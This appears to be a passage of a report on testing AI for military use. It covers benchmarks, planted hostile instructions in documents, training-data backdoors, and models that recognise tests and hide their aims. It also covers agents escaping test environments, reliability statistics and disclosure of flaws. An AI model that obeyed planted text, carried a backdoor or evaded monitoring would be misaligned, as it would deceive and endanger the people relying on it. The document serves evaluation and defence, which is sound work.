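The journalist Michael Peck reports that DIU also wants the benchmarks to establish what counts as a good score. Average accuracy is a poor measure for this because it can hide a serious error. If a summary makes 20 statements and one describes a bridge that doesn't exist, it is 95% accurate, but a commander may still send a battalion to that bridge. Testers should count invented claims separately and set a limit on them.

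Language models invent answers often enough to matter. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. For questions about things that did not exist, the rate reached 94%. A model given the relevant reports should do better, and newer models may too. A military test should still include questions that cannot be answered from the reports and count how often the model's output states that the answer is missing.

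The benchmarks must also set fair baselines using open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Anyone can download an open model and keep an unchanged copy. If a vendor's product barely beats the open model, either the product adds little or the task is too easy to tell them apart. If the unchanged copy's score rises after the testers revise the benchmark, the benchmark has become easier.

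DIU also asks for benchmarks that resist gaming. A vendor that has seen the tasks can train its model on them, and running the test on the vendor's own computers can expose every question to the vendor. Testers therefore need to run their held-back tasks where the vendor cannot read the logs.

### Planting misleading and hostile content

An enemy who wants to influence an intelligence summary can put text where the model will read it, such as on a website or in a captured file. The text may contain a false claim or a hostile instruction, and testers should judge the two differently. A false claim, such as an invented sighting of a missile launcher, can deceive an analyst too, so testers should compare the model's results with an analyst's. A hostile instruction might tell the model to leave a certain unit out of the summary. Few analysts would follow such an instruction, so the acceptable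 failure rate is close to zero.

A simple design uses four versions of each packet of reports: the original, one with a harmless extra paragraph, one with a false claim and one with a hostile instruction. The harmless paragraph is a control for the effect of added length. In a hypothetical test of 200 packets, the model summarises 180 correctly in the original version, 174 with the harmless paragraph and 144 with the hostile instruction. The version with the hostile instruction therefore produces 36 fewer correct summaries than the original, of which 6 are due to the extra length and 30 to the instruction itself.

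Testers should also log whether the system retrieved the planted document. If its search tool never found the document, the test does not show whether the model would resist it. They should count the genuine reports that the system discards as suspicious, because a system that ignores everything unusual would do well against planted content but might ignore the first true report of a surprise attack.

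Testers have to score an agent's actions as well as its text. An agent that sends a secret file to the wrong address has failed, even if it then produces a perfect summary. Testers can run the agent on copies of the mail and file systems so that such a mistake harms nobody.

An enemy can also plant documents earlier, in a vendor's training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by researchers at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The models tested had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so being about 20 times larger gave no protection. The paper infers that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That is plausible, but the largest leading models are much bigger than any in the experiment.

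An analyst's model might consistently underestimate the enemy, and a test that reports only overall accuracy could miss this bias. If a model underestimates enemy strength in 30 cases and overestimates it in 5, testers should investigate, whatever the cause. The risk is greater when many offices share one model. Ten analysts reading the same reports will usually make different mistakes and can correct one another, but they may all repeat the same error if they rely on one model's summary.

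### A crowd of testers in military medicine

Automated attacks find only the kinds of fault that someone has programmed them to look for. In late 2024 CDAO instead worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that recruits large groups of people to look for faults. According to Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts. They tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. These tasks resemble intelligence work in which a model condenses a long file or advises a specialist.

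DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) adds that the participants were volunteers who used fictional patients. The volunteers produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to demographics. CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for assessing future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises.

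The exercise shows clinicians can find many possible faults in models they might one day use. It does not show how often the faults occur, because the Pentagon did not say how many conversations produced the 800 findings or how many findings were duplicates. The Pentagon also did not say how serious they were. Volunteers may also be unusually keen on AI or unusually suspicious of it. CDO Magazine's headline, *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), dropped the word "potential", which made the result sound firmer than it was.

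The Pentagon would not name the three models. A spokesperson said the testers had masked the names to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from participants but a weak one for withholding them afterwards. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether a later version fixed any problems. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a more open civilian exercise, which produced a dataset of hostile prompts and expert comments that other researchers can use. The organisers put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at every table. The clinicians supplied difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to probe the models' limits. An intelligence test could pair analysts with engineers in the same way.

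### Cutting or slowing the network

A language model that loses access to half its sources may still write a fluent summary of the rest, so its failure can be harder to notice than that of a vehicle, which may stop when it loses its link. DIU wants the harness to reproduce such conditions in a controlled way.

Suppose a system is meant to summarize 40 reports and the testers cut the connection after 25. A good summary would state that 15 reports were missing. The testers can then give the model the same 25 reports over a working connection and compare the two summaries. If they are equally good, the interruption did no harm beyond withholding the other 15 reports. If the first is worse, the interruption also harmed the summary in some other way, perhaps by cutting a report in half.

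Some systems may switch to a smaller model on a local computer when they cannot reach the main one. Testers have to score that smaller model separately and check that the operator can tell when the system has switched. When testing agents, they should also cut the link just after the agent sends a request, because an agent that receives no confirmation may repeat the request and, for example, order the same fuel twice.

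### Comparing people, AI and both together

DIU wants to know whether a person and an AI achieve more together than either does alone. To find out, testers can split analysts into two groups and give both the same cases. Each group uses the AI for half the cases, and the groups use it for opposite halves, so neither condition gets the easier ones. The following invented results are for 1,000 cases, of which the AI alone gets 850 right:

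| Who decides | Correct when the AI is right (850 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (150 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| AI alone | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| Analysts with AI | 808 | 22 | 830 |

The AI raises the analysts' total from 800 to 830, but it also leads them to abandon 68 correct answers. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage it.

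An enemy can make the bias much more harmful. Suppose planted documents make the AI wrong in half the cases, and the analysts' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong stays the same as before. Analysts would then get about 549 of 1,000 cases right with the AI and about 718 without it, even though the AI helped them in peacetime. Testers therefore need to run the comparison with and without planted content, and report separately the cases in which the AI was wrong.

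People can also trust a machine too little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, in which an AI flew air combat manoeuvres and expert test pilots could override it. The pilots often did so too early because the AI's tactics were unfamiliar. In the invented example, analysts using the AI reject 42 of its correct answers.

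The pace of the test also matters. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people shared the work and each checked one target at a time, each would have about 29 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, the rate that Project Maven now claims according to Kane and Chaudhry, each would have less than 6 minutes. A trial that gives analysts an hour per case would probably make them look more careful than they could be in such a campaign.

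Public accounts of military trials mostly report how long tasks took. CBS News (2026) watched American forces use Maven in the African Lion exercise in Morocco. Its sources said Claude was part of the interface. An officer said that one decision had taken three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. He was relying on his memory of how long such decisions used to take, and better data links or more practice could explain some of the gain.

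The Air Force went further in 2025 with three experiments, called DASH, on AI tools for decision-making. *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, as saying that all the hypotheses proved true. One of the questions was whether the AI was ready. According to the article's headline, targeting time fell from ten minutes to ten seconds. A commander would also need to know how often the operators accepted a bad recommendation, and whether they could have spotted it in ten seconds.

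### Retesting after an update

An update can improve a model's average score while making it worse at one task, and a new model may be wrong in different places from the old one. Analysts who have learned where the old model fails may then check the wrong things. How much to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All of them, including the comparison with analysts |
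| New filters or standing instructions for the same model | Task scores, planted content and refusals of legitimate requests |
| New source of documents | Planted content and network failures |
| New powers for an agent | Planted instructions and attempts to exceed its authority |
| New users or a faster pace | Comparison of people, AI and both together |

Some of this testing fits easily within the Pentagon's target of adopting leading models within 30 days of their release. Running each task in a 2,000-task benchmark five times, at a minute per run and with 50 runs at once, takes under three and a half hours. Automated attacks might add a few days. These estimates assume that the benchmark already exists; writing and validating a new one could take months.

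The comparison with analysts is slower. If 40 analysts each spend half an hour on each of 20 cases, they each work 10 hours and together produce 800 answers. If three markers each spend ten minutes on every answer, the marking takes 400 hours, or a week for ten people. A well-prepared laboratory could finish within 30 days, although finding analysts with security clearance at short notice may be harder than running the trial.

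The laboratory would have to repeat the comparison for each new model. Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1 the Pentagon expanded the number of vendors authorised to supply leading models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each vendor releases a new model every four months, the laboratory would have 24 to test a year. Analysts and markers would spend about 19,000 hours a year on the comparisons, equivalent to about ten full-time staff. That is a small number for the Pentagon, but more than a fifth of DOT&E's 45 remaining posts.

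For small updates, a laboratory could save effort by using analysts only on the cases where the new model's answers differ from the old one's, plus a few unchanged cases as a check. The first version from any vendor needs the full trial, because a new model may also present its answers more persuasively.

Politics can also force a unit to change models. Vincent reports that a contract dispute led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and order staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was "illegal and baseless". A unit that has to replace its model for legal or commercial reasons needs test results for the replacement before it switches.

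The Federation of American Scientists says experts have not agreed how often to retest a model in use. Retesting at a fixed interval would miss an unannounced update on the vendor's servers, even if the vendor has promised to report updates. Running the same few dozen tasks every day takes little computing and would reveal many such changes. On an air-gapped network, the model should change only when someone installs a new version, which makes it easier to know which version the testers tested.

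### Models that can tell a test from real work

All these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers, one of which is text that never appears in a laboratory, such as the name of a particular agency. A model with this backdoor would pass every test, even if it could not reason about its situation. They also consider a more capable model that works out when evaluators are watching and hides its aims. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to sustain such deception, but a model could recognise a test without being able to sustain deception.

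The clues that reveal a test are often obvious, such as invented place names, tidy documents or a mailbox with only six messages. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building tasks from the records of real exercises, including their misspellings and irrelevant attachments. They can also slip test items into routine work, with the agreement of the unit's commander. If an agent stays within its authority in 99% of laboratory runs but only 93% of hidden ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will behave in use. Matching figures are reassuring, but the model may have recognised both kinds of test.

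### Keeping agents inside the test

An agent that treats its surroundings as a test can also attack the test itself. It might search for the scoring rules instead of doing the task, or reach a computer that the testers never meant to include. If a practice network is still connected to a real one, an agent told to find weaknesses in the practice network could start probing the real one too.

Banerjee and Aarne write that those who might tamper with AI systems include hostile states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to Peck, DIU's call includes auditing agents safely.

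DIU wants one harness for many programmes, including automated attacks and tests of agents. A military laboratory should therefore isolate its test environment well enough to contain the most capable agent it expects to test, even though some agents, such as one that drafts supply plans, may never try to leave.

The laboratory should start with no route to outside networks and treat every exception, including shared storage and software updates, as a possible way out. It also has to separate the agents from one another, unless the test is about cooperation, and keep the scorer on a machine they cannot reach. One wrong setting can undo this isolation, so a human team should try to get out of the test environment before each series of runs and after any change to the environment.

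Someone with the authority to stop a run also has to watch the traffic during it, so that the laboratory doesn't first learn of an escape from the victim. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs for the computers on which developers build and run AI, and real-time monitoring of models in use. A laboratory needs both, because an agent that could edit the logs could hide an escape.

An air gap keeps an agent off the internet, but if the test computers share a classified network with working systems, an agent that escapes is already inside the armed forces' defences. The laboratory should therefore use a separate network with copies of the data and erase it after each series of tests. The copies have to be large and untidy enough to resemble the real network, because an agent would recognise an almost empty one as a test.

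## How many runs are needed and what a pass shows

A vehicle can complete a week of trials without failing and still be unreliable. At 12 runs a day, a week gives 84 runs. A vehicle that fails on 3% of runs has about an 8% chance of completing all 84 without a failure. Testers who see no failures should report the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result.

### The limit after a test without failures

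Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one run. It completes one run with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers find the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher failure rate, a clean record would be even less likely. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) gives this formula for inspectors who find no defects in a sample. When the number of runs is large, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same answer.

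| Runs without a failure | Days at 12 runs a day | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Less than 1 | 35% |
| 59 | 5 | 5% |
| 84 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 299 | 25 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 250 | 0.1% |

One failure in 84 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.5% to 5.5%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a laboratory needs 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

Observers can miss failures, for example when a drone's video disappears before impact. If they miss a fifth of failures, ASTM's correction raises the upper limit on the failure rate after 84 clean runs to 4.4%, and the laboratory needs 373 clean runs to show that the rate is no higher than 1%.

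The 95% means that if testers used this method many times, the limit would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular vehicle fails less than 3.5% of the time. To calculate that probability, testers need Bayesian statistics, which combine the results with what they believed beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this approach, which can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If testers treat their earlier simulations as worth 100 clean field runs, 84 more clean runs bring the limit down to about 1.6%. That figure depends on the choice of 100, so anyone relying on it should ask who chose that number and why.

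For systems that work continuously, testers count failures per hour or per mile. After a test without failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the hours tested. The trial of the T38 Devil Ray, a drone boat, lasted 192 hours. A boat that ran that long without failing could still fail as often as once every 64 hours on average.

This kind of testing cannot measure very rare failures. Kalra and Paddock concluded in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates from RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.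 The same mistake would be worse in a short military trial. If no failures occur, the usual bell-curve formula gives a range of 0% to 0% for the failure rate, as if the system could never fail.

Engineers can sometimes find rare faults more cheaply by studying the design than by running more tests. The Department of Defense describes a team that studied the design of a drone controlled by a neural network, after its mandatory safety reviews and before its flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Such an analysis does not estimate how often a fault will occur, so it can supplement test runs but not replace them.

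### The limit covers only conditions like those tested

ASTM's formula assumes that inspectors choose items at random from everything they want to judge, and that the process producing the items stays stable. Military trials rarely meet these assumptions. Testers choose the routes and work in whatever weather they get that week, and developers may update the software the following month. The 3.5% limit therefore applies only to the version tested, in the mix of conditions it was tested in.

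The runs may not be independent either. Suppose a vehicle copes with every route in dry weather but fails on all of them in heavy rain. Twelve runs on one dry day are then little more informative than a single run. Twelve runs on each of seven dry days are closer to seven independent runs than to 84, and rain could still stop the vehicle on up to 35% of days.

The limit also rises when testers divide their runs among conditions. If they spread 84 runs over the 12 conditions of a pairwise design, each condition gets seven runs and its limit is about 35%. A vehicle that never failed in 11 conditions but failed 35% of the time in the twelfth would have an average failure rate of 2.9% and about a 5% chance of completing all 84 runs without a failure. An enemy who can produce the twelfth condition, perhaps with smoke and a jammer, will do so as often as possible. Showing a limit of 1% in every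 condition would take 3,588 runs without a failure, or 299 days.

Laboratories have to balance repetition against variety. Repeating a test under identical conditions shows how much a system's behaviour varies, but little about how it behaves under other conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, so field runs serve mainly to check simulations. If a simulation predicts failure in 60% of runs, seven field runs without a failure would almost certainly mean that the simulation was wrong. Seven runs are a poor check on a predicted failure rate of 2%, because a vehicle that really failed one run in five would still have a 21% chance of completing all seven.

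### What a failed attack shows

The formula is even less useful against an enemy, because an enemy does not choose attacks at random. Suppose that one of 1,000 camouflage patterns always defeats a recogniser and the other 999 never do. A red team that tries 84 different patterns at random has a 92% chance of missing the one that works. If it does miss, its 3.5% limit on the failure rate will still be correct, because only 0.1% of the patterns work, but an enemy who found that pattern could paint it on every vehicle.

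A failed attack shows only that a particular team did not succeed with the time and access it had. The test report should state which methods the team tried, how many hours it spent on each and what it knew about the system. A red team's failure to find a way in is much stronger evidence of security after nine months with access to the model's internal numbers than after two days without it.

A laboratory can partly check a testing team by planting a few weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds only three out of ten and no real ones, that is weak evidence that no real ones exist. Finding all ten would be encouraging, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

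A pass also becomes less informative as attackers learn new methods. The National Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as cyber attacks did in the early 2000s. They also noted that testers can check only for threats that red teams have uncovered, and only if those threats are detectable. A recogniser that resisted every known attack in March may be vulnerable to one published in June, even if the recogniser has not changed.

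### Judging a repair

Suppose a printed pattern makes a recogniser miss a vehicle in 12 of 40 runs (30%). After the developers retrain the recogniser, it misses the vehicle in 5 of 40 runs (12.5%), which looks like a clear success.

Testers can use Fisher's exact test to check whether luck could explain the fall from 12 failures to 5. NIST's *Fisher Exact Test* describes it as a test of independence for a table of counts. Here, that means checking whether failures are related to the version of the model. If the repair had made no difference, chance alone would have divided the 17 failures in 80 runs between the two versions. The test adds up the probabilities of all divisions at least as uneven as 12 and 5, in either direction. The total, called the two-sided p-value, is about 0.10. A useless repair would therefore produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, and researchers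 usually want a p-value below 0.05.

Other versions of the test give different p-values. A statistics text from The BMJ favours the mid-P method, which counts only half the probability of the result that actually occurred, because the conventional method is too cautious. Here the mid-P method gives about 0.06. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, gives 0.0497. A programme manager who chose the one-sided test after seeing the results could therefore announce that the repair had produced a statistically significant improvement. Since retraining can also make a model worse, the two-sided test is a better default, and testers should choose it before the trial.

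More runs would help show whether the repair worked. If the failure rates stayed the same over 80 runs of each version, with 24 failures before the repair and 10 after, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.01. The rough 95% range for the improvement would narrow from 0–35 percentage points to 5–30. But the rates may change, and the extra runs might show that the repair did little. Testers should decide beforehand when to stop, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 makes them more likely to mistake luck for an improvement.

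A repair can improve the recogniser and still leave it too unreliable. If the repaired recogniser fails in 5 of 40 runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 24%. A commander who needs a rate below 10% has no reason to accept it yet.

Testers should also rerun the old version, mixing runs of the two versions in random order on the same days. Otherwise, they may credit the repair with an improvement that came from better light. Developers also tend to repair whatever scored worst, and the worst score is often partly due to bad luck, so it would probably improve on a second test even without a repair.

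The retest must include attacks the repair was not built against. If new patterns caused 12 failures in 40 runs before the repair and 11 in 40 after it, the model has probably learned to recognise one pattern and is still vulnerable to others, so the enemy only needs to switch patterns. The red team should also get time to study the repaired model and design an attack against it.

The retest should also include ordinary runs without any attack. According to the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, training more than once on the same data can produce different models. A retrained recogniser may therefore have lost an ability the old one had, such as detecting lorries at dusk.

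### The decision after testing

The result leaves the people responsible for the system with four options:

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Repair and retest | A failure that testers can reproduce, a likely cause, and a plan to test old attacks, new attacks and normal use |
| Restrict use | Good results within the proposed limits, and proof that operators can tell when they are about to leave them |
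| Accept the risk | An upper limit on the failure rate, the likely harm from each failure, a comparison with the alternatives, and the name of the person accepting the risk |
| Reject | A failure rate clearly above a threshold set beforehand, and no repair or restriction likely to reduce it enough in time |

Restricting a system's use often makes sense for natural conditions. The Department of Defense recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as people earn qualifications during training, and withholding certification for tasks they have not shown they can do. A vehicle might carry supplies only when visibility is above 300 metres. The crew can follow that rule because they can measure visibility, but they can follow a rule against using the vehicle when the enemy is sending it false satellite signals only if something warns them. Restrictions therefore protect less well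 against attacks designed to go unnoticed.

One way to enforce limits is to add a safety monitor that overrides the AI's dangerous decisions. The Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about an AI that has a validated monitor. This is reasonable if the monitor is simple enough to test thoroughly, but much of the evidence for safety then has to come from testing the monitor. If the monitor has to catch 99% of dangerous decisions, testers need to see it catch 299 in a row, in conditions like those it will face.

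Accepting a risk can be right even when the failure rate is high. A mine-clearing vehicle that gets stuck in one run in ten may be much better than sending soldiers to clear the mines. The same failure rate would be intolerable if each failure meant a strike on the wrong building. A limit of 3.5% allows up to 35 expected failures in 1,000 missions, and the person accepting the risk should see that figure next to the harm each failure is likely to cause.

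Pentagon policy leaves the choice to that person. Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the National Academies, calls for "sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimized" but gives no number. The Department of Defense advises writing down the acceptable risk and range of behaviour before deployment. Its guidebook lets either a responsible person or an organisation make the certification decision, but a named person is easier to identify when something goes wrong. Acceptance of the risk should also expire when the software, the region or the known threats change. Recommendations from international experts, published by CNAS, call for armed forces to analyse and correct hazards before moving a system to a new operational context.

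Rejecting a system can take far fewer runs than approving it. If the requirement is a failure rate below 1% and the system fails three of its first ten runs, testers gain little by completing the other 289 of a planned 299. A system that met the requirement would do that badly less than once in 8,000 ten-run trials. The testers already know that this version is not good enough, though they may want more runs to find the cause.

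Testing should continue after approval because, as the Department of Defense points out, many failures with severe consequences are very rare. The department recommends monitoring systems in use and sending red teams against them. In its 2024 manual, it also requires programmes to define what will trigger new tests, and tells testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers can plot failures over time to predict when a system will be reliable enough, but most of the models they would use ignore changes in the environment, so a new enemy tactic could make the prediction useless.

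### Signs of a misleading pass

An easy way to produce a pass is to choose the threshold after seeing the results. If a drone completes 87% of its missions and the report gives the requirement as 85%, readers can ask for a dated test plan to check whether that requirement was set before the test. They can also use the plan to check whether the definition of a failure changed. For example, a vehicle that stopped for ten minutes may have failed under the original plan but be counted as "delayed" in the final report.

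Excluding runs can have a similar effect. Removing the one failure from a set of 84 runs cuts the limit from 5.5% to 3.5%. Some exclusions are fair, for example when the range loses power before the vehicle starts. Testers should write the exclusion rules beforehand and have someone who does not know how each run ended apply them. The report should still list every exclusion.

Repeated trials are harder to spot because each one may look sound. A vehicle that fails one run in five has a 21% chance of passing all seven runs in a trial. If the trial is held three times, the vehicle has a 51% chance of passing at least once. If a report describes only the successful trial, readers can't tell this vehicle from a reliable one.

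The tested version may also differ from the one that troops receive. Developers sometimes compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which can change its errors, and the Department of Defense tells evaluators to consider this. Its manual requires test plans to track versions of models and data, and to explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. If the vehicle runs a different version from the one named in the report, the limit from the test does not apply to the vehicle until someone shows that the difference is harmless.

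## Deciding who is told what about a finding

A report that listed every run, exclusion and software version would let readers judge a test properly, but it could also show an enemy how to defeat the system. Controlled disclosure is a compromise, in which officials give each recipient only the part of a secret finding that the recipient needs and may see. They can treat it as a procedure with six steps:

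1. Classify each part of the finding separately.
2. List the people who could act on it.
3. Decide what each of them needs in order to act.
4. Remove everything else from that person's version.
5. Check whether the versions, combined with what is already public, reveal the secret.
6. Set a date for reviewing the decision.

Officials who skip the second and third steps may end up with one heavily redacted report that is too vague for the system's operators and still too revealing for the public.

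### How SABER separates its readers

SABER has separate tear lines for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and classified information, but Bastian's diagram of the programme does not show which findings fall into each category. The programme's security classification guide presumably does, but DARPA told bidders to request a copy.

Every SABER test event is at least controlled unclassified information (CUI), and probably higher, because the programme as a whole is Secret. No experimental result is public until someone decides to release it. US permanent residents can do some of the research but may not take part in the CUI or classified work, and a university that employs them needs a plan to keep them away from the classified part. Citizens without a clearance may be able to do unclassified research between the events.

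DARPA also excludes techniques classified above Secret. This makes it easier for cleared members of the red team to share everything with one another, as DARPA intends, but it prevents the team from using the most closely guarded American techniques. A system that survives SABER could therefore still be vulnerable to an enemy with equivalent ones.

DARPA reviews SABER papers before publication, even those by university researchers, because it does not treat SABER as fundamental research, which scientists can normally publish freely. A reviewer can block a paper that would reveal a weakness, but could also block one that would only embarrass the programme, and outsiders would not hear about either. DARPA could reduce the suspicion that it blocks papers to avoid embarrassment by publishing how many it approved, changed and blocked, since an enemy would learn almost nothing from these figures.

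### One finding in four versions

Suppose a red team tests a drone's recogniser, which finds parked lorries by their heat. By day it finds 57 of 60 lorries (95%). In the hour after sunrise, when the lorries and the ground are at nearly the same temperature, it finds 18 of 60 (30%). The team then discovers that a simple treatment of a lorry's cover prolongs the effect until late morning.

These facts need different levels of secrecy. Anyone who has used a thermal camera may know that it struggles around dawn, so classifying this as Secret would protect little. Knowing about the treatment would help an enemy much more. Officials might therefore mark the treatment and the detection rates Secret, mark the dawn problem CUI, and disclose publicly that an independent team tested the drone.

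| Reader | What the version contains | What the reader can conclude | What the reader cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | A warning not to trust an empty screen in the hour after sunrise, or whenever the thermal picture looks flat, and an instruction to check with the daylight camera | When to use another sensor | How an enemy could cause the failure |
| Vendor's cleared engineers | The missed images, sensor settings, software version and treatment | How to reproduce the failure and try to repair it | Which units fly the drone, or where |
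| Legislative committee | Detection rates, the requirement, the cost of a repair, the limits on use and the name of the officer who accepted the risk | Whether to pay for the repair, and whether the forces are using the drone too early | How to treat a cover, or whether the testers measured its effect correctly |
| Public | The version tested, who tested it and for how long, that it met the requirement in 11 of 12 conditions, and the date of the retest | That someone outside the programme found a fault and that a retest is due | Whether the fault is rare or occurs every morning |

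The operators' version is the hardest to write. If it warned only about dawn, a crew would trust the drone at ten o'clock, when treated lorries are still hidden. The words "whenever the thermal picture looks flat" cover this case without describing the treatment. They work only if crews can recognise a flat picture, so the testers have to check this with real operators. If crews can't, the commander should not rely on the recogniser at any time in the morning.

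An enemy may capture the operators' warning and learn that dawn is a good time to move lorries. But withholding the warning would do more harm, because crews would report empty roads every morning, even when lorries were using them.

The vendor's engineers need to know what the treatment is because a repair based only on ordinary dawn images might fail against treated lorries. The red team should still withhold some images and a few variations of the treatment for the retest. If the engineers have no clearance, the testers can give them ordinary dawn images and test the repaired model on treated lorries themselves.

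The committee can use its version to decide on funding, but it has to trust the testers' measurements unless it can send cleared reviewers to examine them. The public version is even less useful. Officials could improve it by adding that the limits on use affect about one mission in eight, which would show that the fault matters. But an enemy who read that figure would look for conditions that occur about that often, and dawn would be among the first they considered.

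### When harmless releases combine

An enemy can combine releases that each reveal little. In the invented case, suppose the 12 test conditions are public and an enemy knows that the drone fails in one of them, so a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Then the vendor advertises for engineers to improve "thermal contrast", which leaves four plausible conditions. An air base later posts a training schedule showing that its drone flights have moved from dawn to mid-morning, which leaves only one.

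Numbers can give away even more. If the test office publishes an average detection rate of 89.6% over the 12 conditions, each weighted equally, and the vendor's brochure claims an average of 95% in the 11 where the drone passed, anyone can calculate the missing rate:

12 × 89.6 − 11 × 95 = 1,075.2 − 1,045 = 30.2

The enemy now knows the secret 30% figure, to within rounding, although nobody published it. To prevent this, the official who clears a release has to know what others have already released, including contract notices, budget requests and transcripts of hearings.

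Officials can check this directly by giving all the public pieces to a few people who do not know the finding and asking them to guess it. If three of five readers independently pick dawn from the 12 conditions, officials should assume that an enemy could too, because random guessing would produce three or more correct answers only about once in 200 tries. They could also ask a language model the same question. The Pentagon removed old test reports for fear that enemies would do the same, so it has reason to try this on its own releases.

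*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar concern from Josh Wallin, who studies AI at CNAS. He warned that an adversary could work out sensitive information from data that officials declassify piece by piece. Officials can use this danger to justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. Officials who withhold a finding for this reason should have to name the other facts and show what the combination would reveal.

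The review date limits how long a bad decision lasts. For the drone, officials could review the secrecy when every unit has the repaired version, when an enemy uses the treatment, or after a year, whichever comes first. If the repair works, they could publish the whole finding, unless an ally still flies the old version. If nobody finds a repair, officials may keep the treatment secret for years, but someone should have to give reasons at each review.

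### A secret flaw in a model that civilians use

A drone's recognition software may have only military users, but a hospital and an intelligence office can use the same language model. Suppose military testers find that a sentence planted in a document makes a commercial AI agent send files to a stranger. The armed forces could filter out the sentence on their own networks and tell nobody, but civilians would remain exposed, as would any military office without the filter.

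The government may soon make more such discoveries. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can choose to give it access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA access before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before they could release a model. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it could have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in a model that foreign officials use.

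Governments and companies already have several ways of handling flaws in ordinary software:

| Process | Who usually finds the flaw | Who hears first | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A government agency | Officials from other agencies | Usually after the maker repairs it, or possibly never if officials keep it |
| Pentagon's vulnerability disclosure programme | An outside researcher | The Pentagon | If the Pentagon permits publication |
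| Coordinated disclosure | An outside researcher or another company | The maker | On an agreed date, usually after a repair |

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process comes closest to the hard case. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of telling the maker about a flaw against the value of keeping it for spying or cyber attacks. It is less clear whether a model's tendency to obey planted text would count as a vulnerability, since no particular line of code is wrong. Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process should change because AI will bring a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Officials may be unable to debate them all.

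The Pentagon's disclosure programme, which dates from 2016, gives outsiders a legal way to tell the Pentagon about flaws in its public-facing systems. An outsider cannot reach a recogniser on a classified network, so the programme does little to uncover flaws in the systems that red-team laboratories test.

Coordinated disclosure usually assumes that the maker can repair the flaw and that publication can wait until then. But a flaw in an AI model may never be repaired, and the same planted sentence may work on several companies' models. When it does, the finder has to tell the competing companies at the same time, because one company's early repair could reveal the flaw to people attacking the others' models.

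Figures from ordinary software support telling the maker early and the public later. Google's researchers found that attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. But Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that when an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication and five more within a week. The researchers suspect that attackers use AI to turn announcements and fixes into working attacks.

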